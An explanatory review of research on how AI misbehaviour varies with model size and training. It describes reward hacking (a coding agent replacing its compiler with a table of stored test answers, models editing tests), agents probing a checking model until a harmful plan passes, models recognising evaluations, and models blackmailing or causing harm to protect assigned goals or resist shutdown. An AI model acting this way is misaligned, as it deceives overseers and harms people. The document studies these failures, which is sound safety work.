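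The agent's actions depend on whose behavior the network is predicting. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 stories in which an operator tells an AI that it is about to be shut down, and the AI resists in 300 of them. In a similar scene, an accurate predictor gives resistance a probability of about 30%. If someone connects it to real tools and it treats its own situation as another such scene, it will resist about 30% of the time. The people who wrote those stories were not recommending resistance, and the model has predicted correctly. A larger model that predicted the stories better would only match the 30% rate more closely.

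There is some evidence that descriptions can influence models in this way. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites an Anthropic finding that models trained on text mentioning undesirable behavior are more likely to reproduce it. The closest evidence on model size comes from the propaganda experiments described earlier. Larger models kept less of the planted bias after instruction training, but the experiments measured stated preferences, not actions.

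### A predictor without goals

LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build a predictor with no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that this is possible, using a mathematical argument without experiments. The proposed system, Scientist AI, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

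The first measure is to label the training text by source. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would become a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven results would enter the training data as plain facts. The predictor would have to infer whether any other claim is true from all the evidence, including who made it. A story about an AI resisting shutdown would be evidence about what its author wrote, so the predictor would have less reason to imitate the character.

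The second measure is to exclude any reward for consequences. Training pushes the predictor toward the probabilities that a fixed dataset supports, and nothing that happens after release may affect that training run. The same rule applies to choosing between finished versions. If a team trained twenty predictors and kept the one whose published forecasts most often came true, it would be doing population-based training by hand.

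The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. In the bank example, separate software would query the predictor for the probability that the bank fails if the system publishes 10%, then repeat the query for other figures. Both 10% and 99% would be consistent. The software would choose between them using an explicit rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the answer with less predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues note that getting accurate answers to these what-if questions is still an open problem.

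The software also checks whether an answer is safe to release. Designers name a harm in advance, and the predictor estimates how much more likely that harm becomes if the system answers. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor might estimate a 55% chance that they would, but if it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, the software withholds the answer.

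### A bound that depends on rarity

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers would raise the risk of the named harm above a set limit despite the release check. They prove that the probability of training one is at most

C × R

We sort the predictors that random initialization could produce into groups with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, which is true of any probability.

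The proof averages over the groups, so the strength of its result depends on the reasons for thinking that R and C are small. C should be small because nothing in the training signal favors dangerous predictors. R should be small because these harms require many coordinated errors. In one example, a predictor has to approve a chatbot's harmful replies 100 times for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

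Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the figure can change enormously. A network uses the same parameters in every conversation, so one mistaken belief, such as the belief that flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If 1% of the predictors in a group held that belief, R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a systematic misunderstanding could be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare and to conflict with other evidence the predictor has learned from. Their expectation seems more plausible for an elaborate deception than for a simple mistake like the one about flattery.

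Neither R nor C can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could refute a proposed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but failing to find them would not show that they are rare. The theorem measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the dataset, so it does not count hazards that the data do not reveal. The case also assumes that nobody selected the data to steer the predictor toward harm, and that the release check keeps even an ideal predictor's answers safe in combination. The paper gives only a list of requirements for the labeling software.

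The formal definition of having no stake in the outcome also has a gap. Bengio and colleagues imagine a marker that moves left or right at each step, where any probability a predictor publishes between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability. The predictor could therefore steer the marker with its forecasts. Their condition requires the predictor to treat left and right as mirror images, which prevents it from drawing the marker toward a point on the right from both sides. The predictor could still draw the marker toward the center, because the center is its own mirror image.

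### Is "prediction" a property of the model?

Bengio and colleagues concede that their guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or the safety of larger agents built on the predictor, which LawZero is now researching.

Some critics think this concession undermines the distinction between predictors and agents. If a network is trained only to classify chess moves by quality, a short program that always plays its top-rated move turns it into a chess player without changing the network. Whether the output is a "classification" or a "move" depends on the program. Similarly, someone who asks the predictor what code a robot should run, and installs whatever it recommends, has given the predictor control of the robot.

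Defenders reply that training still matters. A system trained to bring about an outcome will change its answer if it expects people to respond differently, because it chooses answers for their effects. Except in self-fulfilling forecasts, an honest predictor's answer to a factual question does not depend on what people will do with it. A system rewarded according to a company's share price over several years is very likely to become a powerful agent, while one rewarded only for matching fixed data is much less likely to.

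The defenders have a good argument about hidden goals, but it does not cover the chess example, because an honest predictor can still supply the skill for an agent whose goal comes from somewhere else. Critics also doubt that a system that never acts could compete with agents at science, since records alone are often not enough to tell what causes what, as with fever and infection. Bengio and colleagues would have separate, inspectable code run searches and other tools and pass the results to the predictor as evidence.

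LawZero also wants to use the predictor to check the actions of other AI agents, where even unintentional mistakes could become dangerous. Suppose it wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans, with independent errors. An agent that submits one harmful plan has a 1% chance of approval, but an agent that tries up to 100 versions has a 63% chance of getting one approved (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The agent's search can find the predictor's mistakes, much as a planner finds the errors in its world model, even if the predictor has no goals.

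## Exploiting the test: reward hacking and recognition of evaluations across sizes

Accurately predicting how someone will grade its work can also lead a model to take unintended actions. More capable models tend to be better at finding what a test fails to check, but they can also complete more tasks honestly, so they need shortcuts less often. Rates of reward hacking therefore rise with capability in some studies and fall in others, and the rates for two models of the same size can differ more than twentyfold depending on their training.

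### Passing the tests without doing the task

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to write a compiler that translates programs in the language C into instructions a computer can run. The agent receives some sample programs with their correct outputs and can test its compiler on them any number of times. The developer keeps other sample programs hidden to check whether the compiler works in general.

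In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), an agent given this task first wrote a real compiler. Later in the same run, it put the visible programs through an existing compiler and stored the correct outputs in a table. Its new "compiler" only looked up each program and printed the stored answer.

| Version | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Real compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
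| Table of stored answers, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

The software running the agent kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it kept the table. The table was correctly predicted to pass the tests, but the tests were a poor measure of the task. This differs from model exploitation, in which a bad plan looks good because the world model is wrong.

To exploit a test on purpose, a model has to judge whether its program does the task, whether the tests will accept it, and what the tests overlook. A better picture of the world helps with all three. But the same information would let an honest model warn the developer that the tests are too weak.

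### A model of the evaluator

For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on faulty rewards in four simulated environments. The size of the agent's network was only one of four factors they varied, along with the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of its training. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one, sometimes with a sudden change in behavior at a certain level of capability. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites this work in arguing that correct rewards will become harder to specify as models improve. For example, a model rewarded for producing widely used software might learn to make it addictive.

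*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) studies how a language model learns to judge its evaluator, an ability the paper calls PRIME. The researchers trained models on programming problems with reinforcement learning, using a reward equal to the share of visible tests passed. These tests were incomplete and had three known loopholes. A solution counted as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the visible tests but less than 10% of a complete set not used in training.

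At intervals, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed collection of hacks. They asked it whether each hack solved the problem, whether the hack would pass a limited test, and what would explain any mismatch. The PRIME score is the share of hacks for which two other language models rated all three answers clear and specific.

In a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, clear judgments of correctness appeared after about 27 training steps, predictions about the tests after 47, and explanations of loopholes after 103. Frequent hacking began only around step 164. On a problem that asked it to sort a list, the model sorted the list at step 20. By step 40, it was submitting an object programmed to count as equal to anything, and in its reasoning it treated this as a correct solution. At step 140, it submitted the same trick but stated that it would pass the tests without solving the problem.

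The table shows the results at the end of training for three sizes of Qwen2.5 and for Llama 3 8B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions.

| Model | PRIME score | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.82 | 48% |

The smallest model learned little about the evaluator and rarely hacked. It may also have been too weak to write a working exploit or explain one clearly, so the table doesn't establish that its limited knowledge of the evaluator caused the low hacking rate.

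The rise from 7 to 14 billion parameters is less certain because the two models seem to differ in training as well as size. The 7-billion figures match those Beigi and colleagues report for a base model, without instruction training, while the 14-billion figures match their main experiment, which used an instruction-trained model. The instruction-trained 7-billion model had a PRIME score of 0.74, close to the 14-billion model's 0.78.

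Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest PRIME score but hacked less than the other instruction-trained models of similar size. Its base version scored only 0.65, yet hacked at about the same rate. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training partly suppressed the hacking, but did not test this directly.

They tested whether a model can keep this knowledge without using it. When they switched the 14-billion-parameter model to a reward based on the complete tests, its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its PRIME score hardly changed. When they restored the faulty tests, the model took 22 steps to start hacking frequently again, compared with 164 the first time. A developer who saw only the 3% rate would not have known how quickly the hacking could return.

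Removing the directions associated with the three judgments from the network's activity cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points, which is evidence that the model uses this information. Coding accuracy without an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. However, more solutions failed the visible tests outright, so the intervention is not yet a practical remedy.

### When more capable models hack less

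SpecBench, by contrast, found less reward hacking in models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its 30 tasks range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed, a gap of 97 points for the table of stored answers. Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but those with higher MMLU scores passed more of the hidden ones, so their gaps were smaller, though never zero.

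Deliberate tricks were rare, however. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program could combine two tables and could group rows, but could not group the rows of a combined table. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. An agent can make this mistake without predicting anything about the tests. The smaller gaps of more capable models may therefore mostly reflect better programming, so they are weak evidence that these models are less willing to exploit a test.

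More thorough visible tests did not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) looked for more explicit cheating. They gave agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder that also contained the visible tests, so an agent could copy the expected answers into its program or edit the tests. A language model checked the solutions, and people reviewed those it flagged. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more problems hacked less. Across all developers, newer models did not hack significantly more or less than older ones.

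Gabor and colleagues caution that models may now be hacking on harder tasks instead, since the problems stayed the same while the models improved. Their results give some reason to suspect this. Nine problems had faulty tests, some of which rejected correct answers, so an honest solution could fail. GPT-5, working in OpenAI's Codex software, wrote test answers into its program on four of these nine problems, but on only one of the other 145.

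### Harder tasks bring the shortcuts back

Suppose a model takes a shortcut whenever it cannot do a task honestly but can find another way to pass the tests. The table gives invented figures for three models. The small model, for example, cannot do 70% of easy tasks honestly and finds a shortcut for 10% of those, so it hacks the tests on 7% of easy tasks.

| Model | Finds a shortcut | Solves easy tasks | Hacks on easy tasks | Solves hard tasks | Hacks on hard tasks |
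|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 30% | 7% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Large | 90% | 95% | 4.5% | 50% | 45% |

Of the small, medium and large models, the large one hacks least on easy tasks and most on hard ones, although its willingness to cheat has not changed. A researcher comparing the small and medium models would conclude that capability increases hacking, while one comparing the medium and large models on easy tasks would conclude that capability reduces it.

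Experiments support the part of this explanation about difficulty. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi, including a file containing the solution. Software recorded whether a model opened the file or exploited a planted bug. Making the games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses, raised hack rates for most of the five models and three games. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rates, but not to zero. Some of the recorded hacks may have been innocent, since a model might open a file while exploring, but this would not easily explain why hacks were more frequent in harder games.

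*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) kept the available shortcuts the same and increased the work needed to complete the tasks honestly. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones. All 13 models tested had higher hack rates on the hard tasks, with OpenAI's o3 rising from 11.8% to 19.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 from zero to 1.2%. Chance could explain any one of the smallest increases, but almost certainly not a rise in all 13 models.

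There is less direct evidence that larger models find more shortcuts. In a wider test by Roth and colleagues, the average hack rate was 8.5% for GPT-5.4 and 10.0% for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Most of the difference came from planted bugs, which the larger model exploited in about 7 of 25 runs and the smaller one in about 10. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance.

### Same size, different training

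DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture, pretraining and size (671 billion parameters). After pretraining, V3 learned mainly from examples of good answers, whereas R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. On Thaman's standard tasks, V3 hacked 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, a difference that size cannot explain.

All of the later training differed between the two models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could plausibly encourage reward hacking because it strengthens any behavior that earns reward, including shortcuts. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which Thaman classes as trained with both reinforcement learning and other methods aimed at safety and helpfulness, had rates of zero. What the reward measures and what else the model learns probably matter as much as the use of reinforcement learning.

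Thaman's results also separate capability from hacking.

| Model | Tasks completed | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were almost equally successful, but only o3 hacked regularly. When Thaman restricted access to files, protected the scoring code and checked each step, the average hack rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed barely changed.

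Differences between developers remain large in newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

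| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. But the rates of the two Google models in the table differ almost eightfold, so the developer doesn't reliably predict a model's rate either. The two Google models belong to different generations and product tiers, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of size, training and general capability.

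A falling cheating rate might not mean less harm. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI also warns that more capable models could find cheating methods that are harder to detect and do more damage when they work. If so, comparisons between models would favor the more capable ones.

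### Do larger models recognize tests?

A model can predict what a test accepts without distinguishing a safety test from ordinary use. A model that does distinguish them might behave better during tests than afterward, in which case the rates above would be too low. Two studies used similar probes to test whether larger models represent the difference more clearly, and they reached opposite conclusions.

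Both started from 203 pairs of prompts, in which one version suggests a test and the other suggests real use. At each layer of a network, the researchers subtracted the average activity for real use from the average for tests. They scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction v. A new prompt with activity h then gets the score

s = h · v

They applied this to 400 other prompts and calculated the AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random prompt from one group above a random prompt from the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

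Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that models' recognition of evaluations rises with size as a power law between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. Their trend covers the Gemma-3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1 families, but includes more than two sizes only for Gemma-3. They left out Qwen2.5, whose results did not rise with size, citing reports that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks in training. This exclusion makes the trend look more regular.

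Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5, and found no power law. The last column gives the accuracy of the models' own answers when asked directly whether each prompt came from a test or from real use.

| Model | Parameters | Best AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
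| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

The AUROC goes up and down in Qwen2.5 and falls steadily in Gemma 2. With 400 prompts, chance alone can easily move an AUROC by 0.03, so some of Qwen's smaller changes may be noise, but the fall in Gemma 2 is much larger than that. Manek also checked whether the models had memorized the test prompts and found no sign of it, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen.

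The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Qwen2.5 is the only model family they share, and neither found that recognition rose steadily with size in it. Chaudhary and colleagues also tested Gemma-3 and Llama 3.1 models, while Manek also tested Gemma 2 and two small Llama 3.2 models. Recognition could rise with size in one generation of models and fall in another because developers changed the training data.

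They also scored the probes differently. An AUROC of 0.3 separates the two groups of prompts as well as 0.7 does, but in reverse. Chaudhary and colleagues measured the distance from 0.5, so they counted the two values equally. Manek took the highest AUROC and would have passed over a strongly reversed layer. Both compared model sizes using only the best layer in each network. Larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances of a high score by luck, which could exaggerate any rise in scores with size.

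The layer where the probe worked best also changed with model size. In Qwen2.5, it was near the end of the network at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and near the beginning at 14 and 32 billion. Probing every model at the same depth could therefore show a rise or a fall with size, depending on the depth chosen.

Models with a high AUROC could not always report the difference. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters had the best AUROC in its family but answered the direct question slightly worse than chance. The probe may partly detect writing style, since test questions often read differently from everyday requests. Neither study measured whether a model behaves differently when its activity separates tests from real use, so neither shows whether test results are misleading.

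## Consistent wrong goals or erratic mistakes: how failures change with size

An agent that has learned to game its tests will probably do it again when it can, but the agent that bought 72 eggs nobody asked for might have ordered correctly on a second try. Larger models usually make fewer mistakes overall, but their remaining mistakes do not reliably become more consistent. Most of this evidence comes from exam questions, from which we can learn little about a model's goals. When researchers made one model choose between its goal and avoiding harm, its choices were mostly consistent and often harmful.

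### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Squared bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance measures how much the individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, over a whole set of questions:

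error-incoherence = total variance / total error

An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time. Suppose a coding agent passes a test in 6 of 10 runs, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Its average score is 0.6, so its squared bias is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Its total error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, and its error-incoherence, the share of that error due to variance, is 0.24 / 0.40 = 60%.

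That 60% is also the agent's pass rate, and the two are always equal for a single pass-or-fail test. So an agent that improves from never passing to passing half the time goes from 0% to 50% error-incoherence. The link is weaker over many tests, because tests the agent always passes add nothing to either total.

Error-incoherence can also rise when a model becomes less erratic, as in this invented comparison.

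| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger model | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 53% |

The larger model makes fewer consistent mistakes and varies less between attempts. Its error-incoherence more than doubles only because squared bias falls more than variance does (77% compared with 20%).

### Easy questions, hard questions and a toy optimizer

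Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of size by testing Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Accuracy rose with model size in every group, and rose fastest on the hardest questions.

On easy questions, error-incoherence fell as models grew. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every difficulty group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions, so it made up more of the remaining error. The pattern was similar on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Gemma 3 models also tended to become more incoherent as they grew on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

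A second experiment used much smaller networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Hägele and colleagues trained them to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function, in this case a bowl-shaped one. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks followed the correct path for longer, and bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

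This variance differs somewhat from that in the exam experiments. The networks always produced their most likely output, so the same starting point would lead to the same result every time, and the variance came from differences between starting points. The smaller networks' errors looked more consistent partly because these networks tended to get stuck after a while, which kept their variance down.

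### Longer reasoning and less consistent mistakes

Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models all made less consistent mistakes on questions they reasoned about for longer. Mistakes were also less consistent on software tasks that took more actions. On GPQA, the relation between reasoning length and error-incoherence was nearly identical across Qwen3 model sizes.

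Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain why longer reasoning goes with higher error-incoherence. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although accuracy was similar. But when they gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. A long attempt may therefore be a sign that the model is struggling rather than the reason its answers vary.

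*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that the questions themselves could explain why longer attempts disagree more. Perhaps a short argument can make only one answer to a question look plausible, while a long one can make several look plausible, whichever model writes it. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

Averaging several answers makes a model more consistent. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. If the larger model in the table above averaged eight answers, its variance would fall from 0.08 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 53% to about 13%. An agent can rarely do this with its actions, because most actions, such as placing an order, can't be repeated and averaged.

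### Do mistakes on exams say anything about goals?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The main published objection is that their measurements do not support a conclusion about goals. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a different goal. A small network can fail to reach the bottom of the bowl without aiming for another point. Similarly, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a fact wrong, but its error counts as bias, as would an error caused by a hidden goal.

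Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that a propensity is a tendency to behave in some way, and that a lack of ability can cause one. Sohl-Dickstein also expects trends measured in small systems to predict the errors of superintelligent ones better than thought experiments do. Such trends have often held for a model's total error. That is a reason to expect the trend in the split between bias and variance to continue on similar tasks, but the objection is that exam questions are the wrong kind of task.

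They also disagree about what the size results were. RobertM argues that consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments, and notes that error-incoherence fell in four of the five difficulty groups for Gemma 3. Sohl-Dickstein says error-incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings. One is the bowl experiment, and the other is a survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, people and organizations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Results were mixed in the third setting, Qwen3, which is the only one that compares language models of different sizes.

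RobertM also complains that the paper ignores deceptive schemers, models that hide a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its errors would appear as bias. That is true only if the model acts on its goal in most of the measured runs. An agent that deliberately sabotaged one coding run in ten would have a pass rate of 90%, and therefore an error-incoherence of 90%, the same as an agent that failed one run in ten by accident. A schemer that behaved well throughout the test would make no errors to measure.

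A reply on the team's behalf agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the study measured. The paper's abstract now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the accompanying blog post, which the team revised, but stood by the paper. According to *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026), even the narrower measure combines at least three kinds of failure that have different causes and need different fixes.

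Hägele and colleagues also identify an exception to their conclusion. If training rewards the wrong thing, as in reward hacking, a better model will pursue the wrong goal more accurately. Its other errors shrink while this one remains, so bias would make up most of the remaining error. They believe their tasks had little of this problem, so their results cannot show how common it is. The study is good evidence that size alone does not make a model's remaining mistakes consistent, but weak evidence about what a capable model with a badly chosen goal would do.

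### A choice between a goal and a harm

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave a model a goal that it could protect only by doing something harmful. Their 14 goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. The 18 harms ranged from sending an internal meeting schedule to an outsider to canceling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. Pairing every goal with every harm gave 252 conflicts.

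In the simplest version, the model chose between two options and then carried out its choice with a tool call. It almost always chose the harmful action in 135 conflicts and almost never in 62. In the terms of the Hot Mess study by Hägele and colleagues, most of these harmful choices are bias, with little variance between attempts. By contrast, in one of the study's examples, Sonnet 4 changed its answer on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected, though the researchers picked this example as one of the most variable in their data.

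The choices also followed a pattern. Jaipersaud and Creager first asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, and used the answers to place every goal and harm on a scale. They then fitted

preference for harm = α + β₁ × importance of the goal − β₂ × severity of the harm

where α, β₁ and β₂ are constants. This formula explained about 56% of the variation among conflicts left out of the fitting. So the model was not choosing at random, and a more important goal made it more willing to do harm.

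How often the model chose harm depended heavily on how the researchers presented the conflict. The table covers 94 of the conflicts, which they rewrote as short stories or placed in a simulated mailbox.

| Presentation | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Story, choose one of two labels | 37.5% |
| Story, describe the next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Story, make a tool call | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, with the facts and the harmful option stated | 45.3% |
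| Mailbox, with the facts shown but the harmful option left to infer | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, with the facts left to find | 2.8% |

The last figure looks reassuring until we separate two reasons for it. Jaipersaud and Creager write the harmful rate as

harmful rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

In the hardest mailbox, the model neither did the harm nor refused to in 84% of runs. It reached a decision in the other 16%, and about 18% of those decisions were harmful. A more capable agent might find the relevant emails more often. If it reached a decision in 90% of runs and the same share of those decisions were harmful, its overall harmful rate would be about 16% instead of 2.8%. The small web agents that failed before reaching a dark pattern had misleadingly low scores for the same reason.

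That is only a calculation, because Jaipersaud and Creager tested a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Their experiment provides no evidence about whether larger models are more or less likely to cause harm to protect a goal.

### How far to trust such tests

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 earlier studies of behavior that could make AI hard to control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether its test measures what it is supposed to, whether it covers the full range of that behavior, and whether the result would hold in real use.

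The review rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, though it was often unclear whether a model was pursuing a goal or matching a pattern in an artificial prompt. No study scored high on whether its result would hold in real use. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and its selection probably favors striking results, because the team chose studies partly for their influence.

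The same three questions apply to the goal experiments. The models' choices tracked the stakes, which is some evidence that the test measures a real trade-off. But a prompt that permits only two options, one of them harmful, may measure how a model solves a puzzle more than what it would do at work. The 18 harms cover a fairly broad range, with six categories that include deception, coercion and sabotage. The results are weakest as evidence about real use. Asking for a tool call instead of a sentence raised the rate of harmful choices by 26 points with the rest of the story unchanged, so we can't use any of these rates to forecast what a deployed agent would do.

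A model's view of the situation can matter too. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested models in simulations where they could blackmail people or leak documents. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the scenario was real than when it stated that the scenario was a test. At the time, Anthropic had not seen such behavior in real deployments. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) added four more failures in newer models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

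More realistic tests would help, but Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers can responsibly make them realistic enough to test for the most dangerous behavior. For example, researchers shouldn't test a model by giving it the chance to cancel a real emergency dispatch.

### OpenAI's published incidents

Incidents in actual use are not artificial in this way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and began monitoring whole runs before restoring limited access. It attributes part of the risk to persistence, which gives a model more opportunities to take an unwanted action. Longer tasks would therefore produce more incidents even if the model were no more likely to misbehave at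 any given step.

In September 2026, OpenAI released six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). It also plans to track misalignment regularly (ABC News, *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly*, 2026). It disclosed four more cases in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

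These cases show that agents take serious unwanted actions outside simulations. They can't isolate the effect of size, because the agents may also differ in their training, tools, permissions and how much people use them. A single incident, like the order of eggs, also can't show whether a failure was consistent or erratic. A developer with a complete record could restart the same agent from the same point many times in an isolated copy of the environment, then do the same with a smaller model trained the same way.

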